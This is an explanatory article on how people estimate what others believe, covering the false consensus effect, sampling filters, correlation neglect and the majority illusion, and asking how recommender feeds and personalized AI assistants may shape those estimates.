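# Personalized AI assistants and people's ability to judge what others believe

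## Estimating what others believe, and how the estimates are scored

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, such as a guess that about a third of the country supports a planned congestion charge. Few people have seen a poll when they make such a guess, so they rely on their own opinion, what friends and colleagues say, and the posts, articles and headlines they have seen. Ranking software on social media has chosen much of that material for years. AI assistants now choose some of it too, and they also summarize what they find and adapt it to the person asking. Whether this makes people's guesses about one another worse than social media already had is an open question, and few experiments have measured it directly.

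A person's guess about national support for the charge is separate from their own view of it, which is a first-order opinion. An assistant might persuade a user to support the charge without changing the user's estimate of national support, or change the estimate without changing the user's own view. Experiments on whether chatbots persuade people therefore do not settle whether chatbots mislead people about what others believe. People also estimate event frequencies, such as how often burglaries happen in a city or how often a drug causes side effects. The true figure in these cases does not depend on anyone's opinion, but people estimate it in much the same way, from the cases they have heard of.

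These estimates affect what people do. Someone who thinks that nearly everyone disagrees may keep quiet, and if enough people do this, the group can end up in pluralistic ignorance, where most members privately hold a view but think that most others do not. People follow norms partly because they think others follow them. Voters who do not want to waste a vote on a hopeless candidate need to estimate how others will vote. Estimates of how often events happen usually matter because they affect how people handle risk. A household that overestimates burglary may buy locks it does not need, and one that underestimates flooding may go without insurance.

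### Two scores that can disagree

Estimation error is the distance between a person's estimate and the true share or frequency. If the true share of supporters is *t* and a person guesses *g*, the error is |*g* − *t*|, and a population's mean error is the average of these distances. The own-view gap is the average guess among people who hold a view minus the average guess among those who do not. A positive gap indicates the false consensus effect, the tendency of people who hold a view to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who do not hold it. Computing an error requires a trustworthy value for *t*, which usually comes from a large survey and depends somewhat on how the question was worded. The gap requires no true value, so it is convenient where the public has not been properly polled. Estimates of event frequencies have an error but no own-view gap, since there is no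 view to hold.

Suppose that 40% of the country supports the congestion charge. Supporters guess 60% and opponents guess 20%, so the own-view gap is 40 points and the mean error is 20. Now an assistant tells everyone that support is at 65%, and everyone believes it. The gap falls to 0 and the mean error rises to 25. Measured by the gap alone, people would appear to have stopped projecting their own views, even though everyone's estimate is less accurate than before.

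The gap can also grow while the error shrinks. Suppose everyone first guesses 70%, so there is no gap and the error is 30 points. If supporters then lower their guess to 50% and opponents lower theirs to 35%, the gap grows to 15 points, but the mean error falls to 7 points, because supporters are off by 10, opponents are off by 5, and opponents make up 60% of the population.

The two scores are partly related. If supporters' and opponents' estimates differ by 40 points on average, both groups cannot be right. With 40% of the population in support, the mean error must be at least 16 points, which occurs when opponents are exactly right and supporters are 40 points too high. Even when the gap is zero, the error can be any size.

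A study that reports how close the public's average guess came to the truth can also make people look far better informed than they are. In the original example, the average guess is 36%, only 4 points from the true figure, although no individual guess is closer than 20 points. Someone deciding whether to speak up relies on their own estimate, so researchers have to calculate each person's distance from the true figure first and then average those distances.

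Social media that sorts material by interest could plausibly push supporters' and opponents' estimates apart, which would appear in both scores. An assistant that uses a single model to answer a very large number of people could push all their estimates in the same wrong direction, which would appear only in the error.

### Search page, recommender feed and personalized assistant

A recommender feed is a ranked stream of other people's posts or articles, chosen by predicted engagement or interest. A personalized assistant is an AI system that answers questions, writes summaries or sends alerts in its own words, using information it has or infers about the user. The older search page is a useful third case because the user has to ask for something and then choose among the results.

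| | Who selects | Whether separate voices stay visible | What the system can draw on about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Software ranks pages for a query; the user picks which to open | Yes, as links to named sites | The query, location, often past searches |
| Recommender feed | Software ranks posts without a query; the user scrolls and skips | Yes, each post has an author and often a count of likes | Follows, clicks, viewing time |
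| Personalized assistant | The model picks the sources and also what to repeat from each | Often not; one text, sometimes with links | Chat history, stored memories, connected accounts |

The middle column probably matters most for second-order beliefs. A feed shows people a filtered sample, one that favors some kinds of case over others, and people tend to treat such a sample as if it were random, an error called selection neglect. But they can still inspect the cases. Someone who scrolls past twelve angry posts about the congestion charge can notice that nine of them come from motorists' groups. If an assistant writes instead that "many people oppose the charge", the reader has no posts to inspect and must decide what share "many" means.

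Actual products can fall under more than one of these columns. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links, so part of the results page is an assistant's answer. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that Google shows original reporting instead of summaries for some queries about breaking news, but offers summaries for more contextual questions related to the news. A question about what the public thinks of a policy would often be contextual.

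The amount of information AI assistants store about their users has grown quickly. *Dreaming*, an OpenAI post about ChatGPT's memory, describes the stages. From April 2024, the chatbot kept a list of "saved memories", mostly things users had told it to remember. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past conversations and writes memories without being asked, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up. OpenAI evaluates the system on whether it carries context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date, all of which measure how well it fits the user. The post's examples are camera gear, a trip to Singapore and a takeaway dinner. A note that someone dislikes crowded bars does no harm when ChatGPT recommends a restaurant,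 but experiments are needed to find out whether a note about someone's politics would change its answer about what the country thinks.

Connected accounts increase the supply further. By October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) listed links to mail, calendars, bank accounts and health records, and automations that can prepare a summary whenever something new arrives in a channel the user wants watched. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI introduced on September 29, can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Since late October, Dots have also sent some subscribers unprompted text messages with updates that may be relevant to them. These messages arrive without being requested, like items in a feed, but the system writes them itself, as a chatbot does.

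Meta released its rival agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises unprompted suggestions based on details a person may have mentioned only once. It gives the example of Muse turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. This matters for any comparison of feeds with assistants, because the assistant can draw on what the feed showed a person when it serves that person. Users choose which apps Muse can reach and can tell it to forget things.

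### How many people get news this way

Reports that ChatGPT has a billion users mix up two counts. The market research firm Sensor Tower found that the app had passed a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). OpenAI's July 31 announcement of "more than one billion active users" did not say over what period they were counted. It also covered the company's other products, such as its programming tool Codex, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains. The last weekly figure before that announcement was 900 million, in late February. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, gives the current figure of 1.2 billion weekly users.

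Even that is not quite a count of people. In a 2025 study, researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices could appear twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. Survey data are more reliable for a single country. In the United States, 49% of adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to Ground News' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which summarizes a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026).

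Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The broadest evidence is the annual Digital News Report of the Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford, for which YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In its chapter on chatbots, the institute puts weekly use for news at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of respondents call AI their main source. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette points out that news use is not rising in Britain or the United States, although general chatbot use has increased in the United States.

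Pew's American figures are even lower, though they date from August 2025. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports a survey of 5,153 adults in which 2% said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said they sometimes did, and 75% said they never did. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reported that when Pew asked in 2025 where people turn first for breaking news, 36% named a preferred news organization, 28% a search engine, 19% social media and 1% a chatbot.

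These surveys ask about "news", so they may miss some of the relevant use. A person who asks an assistant whether most people want the congestion charge, or who pastes in an article and asks what the fuss is about, may not think of that as getting news. The Reuters Institute found that among people who do use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) and having it summarized (34%). A question about what other people think of a story would most likely come up as a follow-up.

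People who use chatbots for news also differ from the public as a whole. In the youngest age group, 17% use them this way, compared with 5% in the oldest. The share is 16% among people who place themselves very far to the left and 15% among those very far to the right, which the Reuters Institute attributes partly to their stronger interest in news. If chatbot users had less accurate second-order beliefs than other people, the chatbot might be the cause, or young, politically committed people might guess differently to begin with. Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to use an assistant can separate these explanations.

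So far, people mostly use assistants in addition to feeds. In 2026, 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organizations' own sites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Adding chatbots raises the combined total for outside platforms only to 56%. If that total is the share of people who use at least one of them, roughly four out of five chatbot news users also get news from social media or video, and their estimates of public opinion would reflect both chatbots and feeds.

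Search looks more exposed. GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network, interprets the same data as a sign that chatbots have begun to take news use away from search engines, though a survey of this sort cannot show which habit a given person dropped. Across 27 markets, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search and 17% for social media. But only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of those users say they regularly click through.

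Fewer figures are available for the new personal agents. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in the agent's first month and a half, but not how many use it regularly. OpenAI limited Dots to its more expensive plans until December 2, when it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers at no extra cost, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

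## How people project their own views onto others

People who have never seen a poll on a question still know their own answer to it. In 1931 the psychologists Katz and Allport noticed that the more students admitted to cheating on exams, the more cheating they expected from other students. According to *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994), more than a hundred studies over the next six decades found a similar link between people's own characteristics and their guesses about others. Psychologists call this projection. It is much older than online feeds or AI assistants, so people's guesses would probably still differ somewhat with their own views if both disappeared.

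### The Stanford experiments

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the pattern its best-known name and reported four studies of it among Stanford undergraduates. In the first, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks whether you like shopping there, then says a crew has filmed your friendly answer and asks you to sign a release for a television commercial. The other stories asked students to choose between individual and group term papers, to pay or contest a speeding fine, and to vote in a referendum on the space program. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option before saying what they would do themselves.

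Imagined choices may differ from real ones, so Ross and colleagues also made a real request. An experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to count the people who commented. Students could refuse and still get their course credit. They marked their decisions privately and then estimated how many others would agree. Another 104 students only read about the request and said what they would have done.

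| Option | Share who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who did not | Own-view gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the release for the commercial | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write individual term papers | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the speeding fine by mail | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space program | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |
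| Wear the sandwich board (imagined) | 52% | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60% | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |

In every case, students who chose the option thought it was more common than the other students did. The gap was widest for the real request to wear the "Repent" sign. Students who agreed guessed that 63.5% would agree, those who refused guessed 23.3%, and in fact exactly half agreed.

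Ross and colleagues defined the false consensus effect in relative terms because people do not always overestimate how many others agree with them. The effect is that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. Someone who would walk a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but probably thinks it less unusual than the rest of us do. If the students' own answers are taken as the true share, those who preferred individual term papers underestimated their own majority by about 13 percentage points. The effect still appeared because those who preferred group papers underestimated that majority by 34. With the speeding fine, both groups overestimated how many people would pay.

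The remaining study showed that the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories on 35 items, such as shy or not shy, and estimated the percentage of college students in each category. The gap went in the expected direction on 32 of the 34 usable items, but it passed even a lenient statistical test on only 17. Supporters of women's liberation estimated that 57.3% of students supported it, while other students estimated 33.4%. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63.3% of students agreed, while the others estimated 34.6%. But students who were left of center and students who were not gave almost the same estimate of how many were (59.7% and 58.0%), and there was no reliable gap for everyday activities such as playing tennis. Perhaps students could see how often their friends played tennis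 but had little more than a hunch about what others expected of the Supreme Court.

Ross and colleagues also found that people draw stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who chooses differently from them. Students who refused the sandwich board thought wearing it revealed a lot about a person and refusing revealed less. Students who wore it saw little difference. People who underestimate how common an opposing view is may therefore also think its holders are stranger than they are.

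The basic result has held up. Klein and colleagues repeated Ross and colleagues' study in 2018 as part of Many Labs 2, a large project that reran well-known psychology experiments. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science network, lists the attempt as successful. In 1985 Mullen and colleagues combined 115 tests from 23 studies and found a highly significant effect of moderate size, according to *False Consensus Effect* by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári. The effect was smaller when people judged many items, estimated for a very broad population, or stated their own choice before estimating. Because "the country" is a very broad population, the sandwich-board figures probably overstate the gap to expect on national issues.

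### Why people project

Ross and colleagues proposed several causes. One is that people are most familiar with the views of friends and coworkers, who tend to share their background and interests and so are an unrepresentative sample. Researchers who study social sampling treat this as the main source of the error. Another proposed cause is that people can recall or imagine the choice they would make more easily than the opposite one.

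An ambiguous question can produce a gap even among people who have never discussed it with anyone. A student who imagined a charming film crew outside the supermarket would expect to sign the release and expect others to sign too, while a student who imagined a pushy crew would expect refusals. Both may be right about the scene they imagined. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) tested this idea and found larger gaps on items that left more room for interpretation. A question about "a congestion charge" is also open to interpretation. Someone who pictures a small fee in the city center may support it and expect others to, while someone who pictures a heavy fee on every commute may oppose it and expect others to oppose it too.

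The last proposed cause is that people may want to feel that their choices are normal. The evidence for this is weaker. If people inflated their estimates to justify a choice they had just stated, the effect should be larger when they state the choice before estimating, but Mullen and colleagues found no such increase. Krueger and Clement tested whether people simply attribute desirable traits both to themselves and to others. They had students rate how desirable each trait was, and the gap remained after they controlled for those ratings. A more general wish to resemble other people could still play a part.

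Most of this evidence is correlational, so people might also become more willing to wear the sandwich board because they think most others would. Krueger and Clement tested this by telling some students that 20 people had all agreed to wear it, then asking what they would do themselves. Of these students, 43% said they would agree, compared with 31% of those who had decided before hearing about the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but conformity may well explain some of the gap.

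People's own experience can also bias their estimates of how often events happen, and conformity cannot explain this when people did not choose the events. Krueger and Clement describe a study in which patients whose kidney transplants had succeeded estimated a higher general success rate than patients whose transplants had failed or who were still waiting. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) suggests that people in chilly places may doubt global warming for a similar reason.

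Technology can affect some of these causes more than others. Software that changes whose opinions a person sees can directly change the sample they estimate from and the examples they remember. It has less influence over what they picture when they read a vague question, unless it also explains the question to them.

### When projection is reasonable

The psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined the Stanford data in 1989 and argued that the students had been right to treat their own choices as evidence. Each student belonged to the population they were guessing about, so their own choice was a sample of one from that population. Krueger and Clement set out the argument using Bayes's rule, the formula for updating beliefs in light of evidence.

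Suppose that someone knows nothing about national support for the congestion charge. Let *p* be the share who support it, and let every value from 0 to 1 be equally likely at first. A randomly chosen person supports the charge with probability *p*, so a supporter who counts their own view as one random observation should now consider high values of *p* more likely. The probability density changes from 1 to 2*p*, and the best estimate is the average

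∫₀¹ *p* · 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

An opponent should use the density 2(1 − *p*) instead, which gives

∫₀¹ *p* · 2(1 − *p*) d*p* = 1/3.

The own-view gap is 33 points, even though neither person has made an error of reasoning. They guess differently because they have different evidence, and their guesses would be less accurate if they ignored their own views. Averaged over all possible true shares, the mean error is 25 points if everyone guesses 50%, and just under 20 points if supporters guess 2/3 and opponents guess 1/3.

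The justified gap shrinks quickly as people learn about others. If a person has also learned the views of *n* randomly chosen people, *k* of whom support the charge, a supporter should estimate (*k* + 2)/(*n* + 3) and an opponent (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 3). The gap is 1/(*n* + 3), which is 33 points when *n* is 0 and about 4 points when *n* is 20. The average gap in the four Stanford stories was 17 points, which would be justified if the students had seen about three other people choose. The stories described unfamiliar situations, so the students could plausibly have known that little. The same gap would be much harder to defend on an issue that people have argued about for years.

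Projection can also help people rank opinions by popularity. Hoch argued in 1987 that most people are in the majority on most questions, because majorities contain more people. Someone who assumes that their own preferences are the popular ones will therefore usually be right. In this case, a large own-view gap could mean that people are using useful evidence, and a system that removed the gap could make their estimates worse.

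### Testing for excess projection

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is justified, because the statements a person agrees with really are more popular on average. They tested whether people project too much. They recorded whether each person agreed with each of many statements and what percentage of others the person thought would agree. They then subtracted the true percentage from each estimate and correlated the differences with the person's own answers. Someone who projects by the right amount will give higher estimates for the statements they agree with, but should not overestimate those statements more than the others. If they do, the correlation is positive, which Krueger and Clement call a truly false consensus effect.

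They illustrate this with a moviegoer who likes actors A, B and C but dislikes D. The true shares of people who like these actors are 70%, 70%, 30% and 30%. If the moviegoer guesses 80% for each of the first three and 20% for D, the errors are 10, 10, 50 and −10 points, and the correlation between the moviegoer's own likes and these errors is 0.66. If the guesses are 60% and 40% instead, the ranking of the actors is the same but the correlation falls to −0.17, because the moviegoer has projected slightly too little.

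In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, 122 students at Brown University answered 40 items from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many American adults would agree with each. The average correlation was 0.16, a modest degree of excess projection. The researchers warned some students about the bias and showed some the true percentage after every guess, but neither step reduced the correlation. The feedback did lower the students' mean error from about 22 points to about 19.

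The same experiment also supports Hoch. The students were only slightly better than chance at telling popular statements from unpopular ones, and this small ability disappeared when Krueger and Clement controlled for the students' own answers. The students apparently knew little about American adults beyond what they could infer from themselves.

Part of the excess projection may come from the study's design. Brown undergraduates are not a random sample of American adults, and Krueger and Clement left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agree with. A student who assumed at first that every percentage was equally likely would have projected too much on the remaining statements, although feedback should have helped correct this.

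Krueger and Clement avoided these problems in a later experiment. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked how many participants had agreed to wear the sign. They then asked the students to imagine meeting one participant by chance, then three, then twenty, all of whom had agreed. At first, students who said they would wear the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who said they would not. After twenty participants who had all agreed, the gap was still about 15 points, while the formula above gives about 4. Students who would have refused still guessed only 52%, although the formula gives 91%. Another 97 students did the equivalent task with colored chips drawn from an urn. After twenty blue draws, they estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, when the correct answer was about 95%. People seem to learn too little from samples in general, and even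 less from samples of other people.

Engelmann and Strobel (2001) reached a different result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*. They had groups of 16 people make simple choices, such as whether to take their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half the rounds, participants saw the choices of four randomly selected group members before estimating the rest, and they earned money for accuracy. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices they saw, which is the opposite of excess projection.

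In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) then tested whether the form of the information mattered. Participants in groups of four each started with €10 and decided whether to run a lottery that took €2 from every member and paid €10 to one of them. They then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had chosen the lottery, and earned €15 if their answer was exact. Some learned directly how many lotteries their own group had chosen. Others saw only their own payoff, from which they could work out the number. For example, someone who ended with €16 must have won one of two lotteries.

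Nine of the groups that received the number directly were mixed, with some people choosing the lottery and others not. In seven of these, those who had chosen it gave lower estimates than the others. When participants had to infer the number, those who had chosen the lottery gave higher estimates in all ten mixed groups. Participants who had to infer the number also spent less time on their estimates than those who received it directly (59 seconds against 77), which suggests that most did not try to work it out. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that people do not stubbornly favor their own view, but do neglect information that takes some effort to extract.

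Payment alone does not explain why their results differ from Krueger and Clement's. In another version of the lottery experiment, participants earned money for accuracy but made their first estimate without information about others, and the usual own-view gap appeared. Krueger and Clement's students received information and still projected, but they were imagining strangers in a hypothetical study, while the lottery participants were learning what people in the same room had just done with real money. People may need to trust a sample before they let it outweigh their own opinion.

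The lottery experiment is a useful model for comparing feeds with assistants, since an assistant can give a percentage that a feed's readers would have to work out. If the result carries over, the assistant could shrink the own-view gap but might not make people more accurate. Participants who were given the number missed the true figure by 3.08 people out of 12 on average, compared with 2.71 for those who had to infer it, apparently because those given the number relied too heavily on a group of four.

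### When most people think they are in the minority

Projection gives people in a majority some reason to think that others agree with them, yet whole populations can show pluralistic ignorance. The largest example comes from the Global Climate Change Survey, which interviewed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022 as part of the Gallup World Poll. Worldwide, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. When asked how many out of 100 people in their country would do so, respondents guessed 43 on average. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries, and 73% of respondents underestimated their country's share by more than 10 points.

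Some of this 26-point difference may come from how the survey measured the true share. People can say yes to an interviewer without paying anything, and respondents may have been guessing how many would actually pay. In a separate sample, Americans who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than those who said no. This is some evidence that the answers reflect willingness to pay, but it does not establish that 69% of the world would pay.

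The same respondents also projected their own willingness onto others. People who gave higher estimates of others' willingness were more likely to be willing themselves, so willing people must have guessed higher on average than unwilling people. The researchers interpret this as conditional cooperation, in which people contribute more when they expect others to. That may be partly right, but projection would produce the same correlation, and a survey at one point in time cannot separate the two. How much willingness would rise if people learned how many others are willing depends on which explanation is correct.

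In *Misperceptions of Public Opinion During Crises*, De León, Geber and colleagues (2025) analyzed 82 weekly surveys conducted in Switzerland during the COVID-19 pandemic, between September 2020 and April 2022. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how important they considered masks, vaccination and a contact-tracing app, and how important they thought the Swiss population considered them. On average, they underestimated public support for masks by 0.61 points, vaccination by 0.35 and the app by 0.33. De León and colleagues consider these errors in the average guess fairly small, but individual respondents were further off.

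People in the minority made much larger errors. On masks and vaccination, the minority were the opponents, who underestimated public support for masks by 1.69 points, compared with 0.43 among the majority, and support for vaccination by 1.25 points, compared with 0.13. De León and colleagues suggest that people with unpopular opinions feel threatened and cope by exaggerating how much support their opinions have. The Bayesian example produces a similar pattern without this motive. If 75% of people support a measure, supporters who guess 2/3 are about 8 percentage points too low, while opponents who guess 1/3 are about 42 percentage points too low.

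The climate survey is harder to explain this way. If a share *t* of the population holds a view and everyone reasons as in the example, the average guess is (1 + *t*)/3. For *t* = 69%, that is 56%, well above the 43% that respondents guessed. Such projection pulls the average guess toward one half, but it never makes a majority look like a minority. Something else must have made respondents pessimistic about their neighbors, such as media coverage that gives climate skeptics more attention than their numbers justify. De León and colleagues offer a similar explanation for masks, the only one of the three measures that everyone could see. People still underestimated support for masks the most, perhaps because someone on a tram full of masked passengers may mainly remember the one without a mask.

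## What happens when people estimate from a filtered sample

A tram passenger who mainly remembers the one person without a mask is estimating from a sample filtered by memory. Friendships, ranking software and chatbots also make some cases more likely to reach people than others, and the same arithmetic applies to all these filters.

### How a filter changes the share people see

Suppose that a share *p* of the population supports the congestion charge, and that a filter is *k* times as likely to show a post by a supporter as a post by an opponent. The share of supportive posts that a reader sees is then

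*q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 40% and *k* is 3, the reader sees 67% support. Suppose supporters get this filter and opponents get the reverse, in which posts against the charge are three times as likely to appear. Opponents then see 18% support. If both groups believe what they see, the own-view gap is 48 points and the mean error is about 24 points, but the average guess is still 38%, close to the true 40%.

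The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Support of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and the filter multiplies those odds by *k*. When *k* is 3, they become 6 to 3, or 67%. When filters act one after another, their factors multiply. If a supporter's contacts are twice as likely to share favorable posts as unfavorable ones, and ranking software then favors those posts by a factor of 1.5, the combined *k* is 3.

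To recover the true share, a reader has to divide the odds by *k*, which gives

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

People who suspect a slant can correct for it accurately only if they know roughly how large it is. Someone who sees 67% support and knows that *k* is 3 recovers the true figure of 40%. Someone who takes *k* to be 2 corrects only to 50%, and someone who takes it to be 5 overcorrects to 29%.

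A reader cannot work out *k* from the posts alone. They would see 67% support if the true share were 67% and there were no filter, if it were 50% and *k* were 2, or if it were 40% and *k* were 3. Reading more posts through the same filter doesn't help them tell which is true. Suppose the true share is 40%. After 12 posts, the usual 95% margin of error around 67% is about 27 points, so the range just reaches 40%. After 300 posts, the range is 61% to 72%, which excludes it. The estimate is no more accurate, but it looks more reliable. More posts help only if they come through a different filter or carry some information about *k*.

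Filters distort estimates by the most percentage points when opinion is fairly evenly divided. When *k* is 3, the largest possible distortion is about 27 points, which occurs when true support is near 37%. A view that 5% of people hold would appear to have 14% support. That error is only about 9 points, but it makes the view look almost three times as common as it is.

### Whether people correct for the filter

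In 1980 Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett gave people a hardship story about a woman on welfare. They told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group neither, according to *Biased sampling*, a page on the website ChangingMinds. The story changed readers' attitudes toward welfare recipients in general, even among those who had been told she was atypical. But the experiment measured attitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about readers' estimates of how common such cases were.

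The psychologist Klaus Fiedler's explanation, proposed in 2000 and summarized by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), is that people accurately record the cases they see but take too little account of how those cases were selected. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) proposes a similar model, in which people describe their sample correctly and then uncritically use its properties to estimate those of the population.

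The model also explains why people can be overconfident when no filter is involved. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, noted that people are often fairly realistic when they judge the probability that a statement is true, but extremely overconfident when they have to give a range that probably contains the answer. In a small random sample, the proportion of cases of a given kind is correct on average, but the spread is usually too narrow. Someone who remembers four random cases might feel almost certain that a fifth will fall between the lowest and the highest, but it does so only 60% of the time. A filter makes this worse because it also shifts the middle of the range.

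In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for a filter when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for accurately estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. It added numbers from the other side only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

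In one task, participants typically saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They knew that two numbers were missing and that both must be below 100, so each would be 70 on average. The correct estimate was therefore (520 + 140)/6 = 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each missing one, and its median estimate was 110. Participants who had to work out the missing numbers themselves gave a median estimate of 120, halfway between the correct answer and the average of the numbers they saw.

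This halfway result comes mostly from combining people who correct fully with people who don't correct at all. About half of the participants followed a consistent method across tasks, and 87% of those did one or the other. In the congestion charge example, where *k* is really 3, readers who take it to be 2 may be less common than readers who take it to be 3 or 1. Feedback after six earlier tasks did not reduce the neglect.

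Enke then asked why so many people ignored the missing numbers. In one variation, the computer chose which numbers to show at random, so participants did not have to correct for selection and only had to remember that each unseen number was worth 100 on average. Many still averaged only the visible numbers. In another variation, Enke made the visible numbers harder to add up without making the missing ones harder to infer, and neglect increased. An on-screen hint to pay attention to the missing numbers reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is full correction and 1 is none. Most of the participants who went wrong apparently never thought about the missing numbers, although some who did may still have struggled with the correction.

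Correcting for a feed or an assistant should be harder than in Enke's experiment, since no one tells users the selection rule or how many cases are missing. But people have reasons to distrust a company's software that didn't apply to Enke's computer, and users do sometimes discount an assistant's slant.

### When many reports repeat one source

A sample can also mislead people when several of its cases share a source. Ten articles about the congestion charge may all rely on one poll, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people count such evidence more than once.

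Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. Participants saw the first computer's estimate directly, then heard from three intermediaries, each of which reported the average of the first computer's estimate and one of the others. In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Because they knew the first estimate was 12, they could work out the other three. The original estimates average 7.75, while the numbers participants saw average 9.88. In the version of the study circulated in 2013, the median answer was 9.2, compared with 7.95 in a control group that saw the original estimates.

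Adding more intermediaries makes the mistake worse. Someone who averages the reports gives the first computer 62.5% of the weight when it should get 25%. With hundreds of intermediaries, the first computer would still get about half, although it should get almost none. The error can go in either direction, depending on whether the first estimate was high or low. A popular but inaccurate poll could therefore mislead readers of many newspapers more than readers of one, because the repetition looks like confirmation.

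Over all ten rounds, the median participant's estimate was about two-thirds of the way from the correct answer to the plain average (0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group), according to the appendix to Enke and Zimmermann's published paper. Tripling the payment made no difference, but this median fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. People can evidently account for repetition when they have little else to keep track of. Enke and Zimmermann also gave two newspaper articles with overlapping forecasts of German economic growth to participants, who again neglected the overlap.

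### What people know about their own circles

Other research suggests that people judge their own contacts fairly accurately. In 2012 Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp asked a large national sample in the Netherlands how characteristics such as wealth, education and health were distributed among the people they knew personally and in the country as a whole. Averaged over the sample, the answers about personal contacts were close to the true national distribution, as they should be if a representative group reports accurately. The answers about the country were less accurate. People who were badly off tended to underestimate how well off others were, and people who were well off tended to overestimate it.

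Galesic and colleagues explain this with a social sampling model, in which people answer questions about the population by recalling the people they know. A supporter and an opponent of the congestion charge, each with mostly like-minded friends, may both describe their friends correctly and still give very different estimates for the country. In terms of the formula, they know *q* well and offer it as an estimate of *p*. This could widen the own-view gap beyond what rational projection justifies.

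The model is also a reason to expect technology to affect some estimates more than others. People learn about their colleagues at work, regardless of what their feeds show them, but they may depend almost entirely on media for the opinions of strangers in other regions.

The Dutch comparison could not show whether each person described their own circle correctly, because errors in opposite directions would cancel in the average. Averaging over circles also counts well-connected people more often, because they belong to more circles. If well-connected people hold an opinion that is rare overall, it can be the majority view among most people's contacts, even when everyone describes their own contacts accurately. Lerman, Yan and Wu named this the majority illusion in 2016.

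In a hypothetical town of 20 people, only three support the congestion charge. All 17 opponents know these three supporters, and each also knows two other opponents, as if the 17 stood in a circle and knew only their neighbors. Three of each opponent's five contacts therefore support the charge, so every opponent sees 60% support when the true figure is 15%. If the three well-known residents opposed the charge and three of the other 17 supported it, none of those 17 would know more than two supporters, and most would know none.

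The filter formula describes this case too. Each well-known supporter appears among the contacts of 17 opponents, while each opponent appears among the contacts of only two others. The ratio, *k*, is therefore 8.5, and with *p* = 15% the formula gives 60%. No software has ranked anything here, and nobody has chosen friends who share their views. A feed that showed the three supporters more prominently would increase *k* further. Whether a real network produces the illusion depends on its shape and on whether the best-connected people hold different opinions from everyone else.

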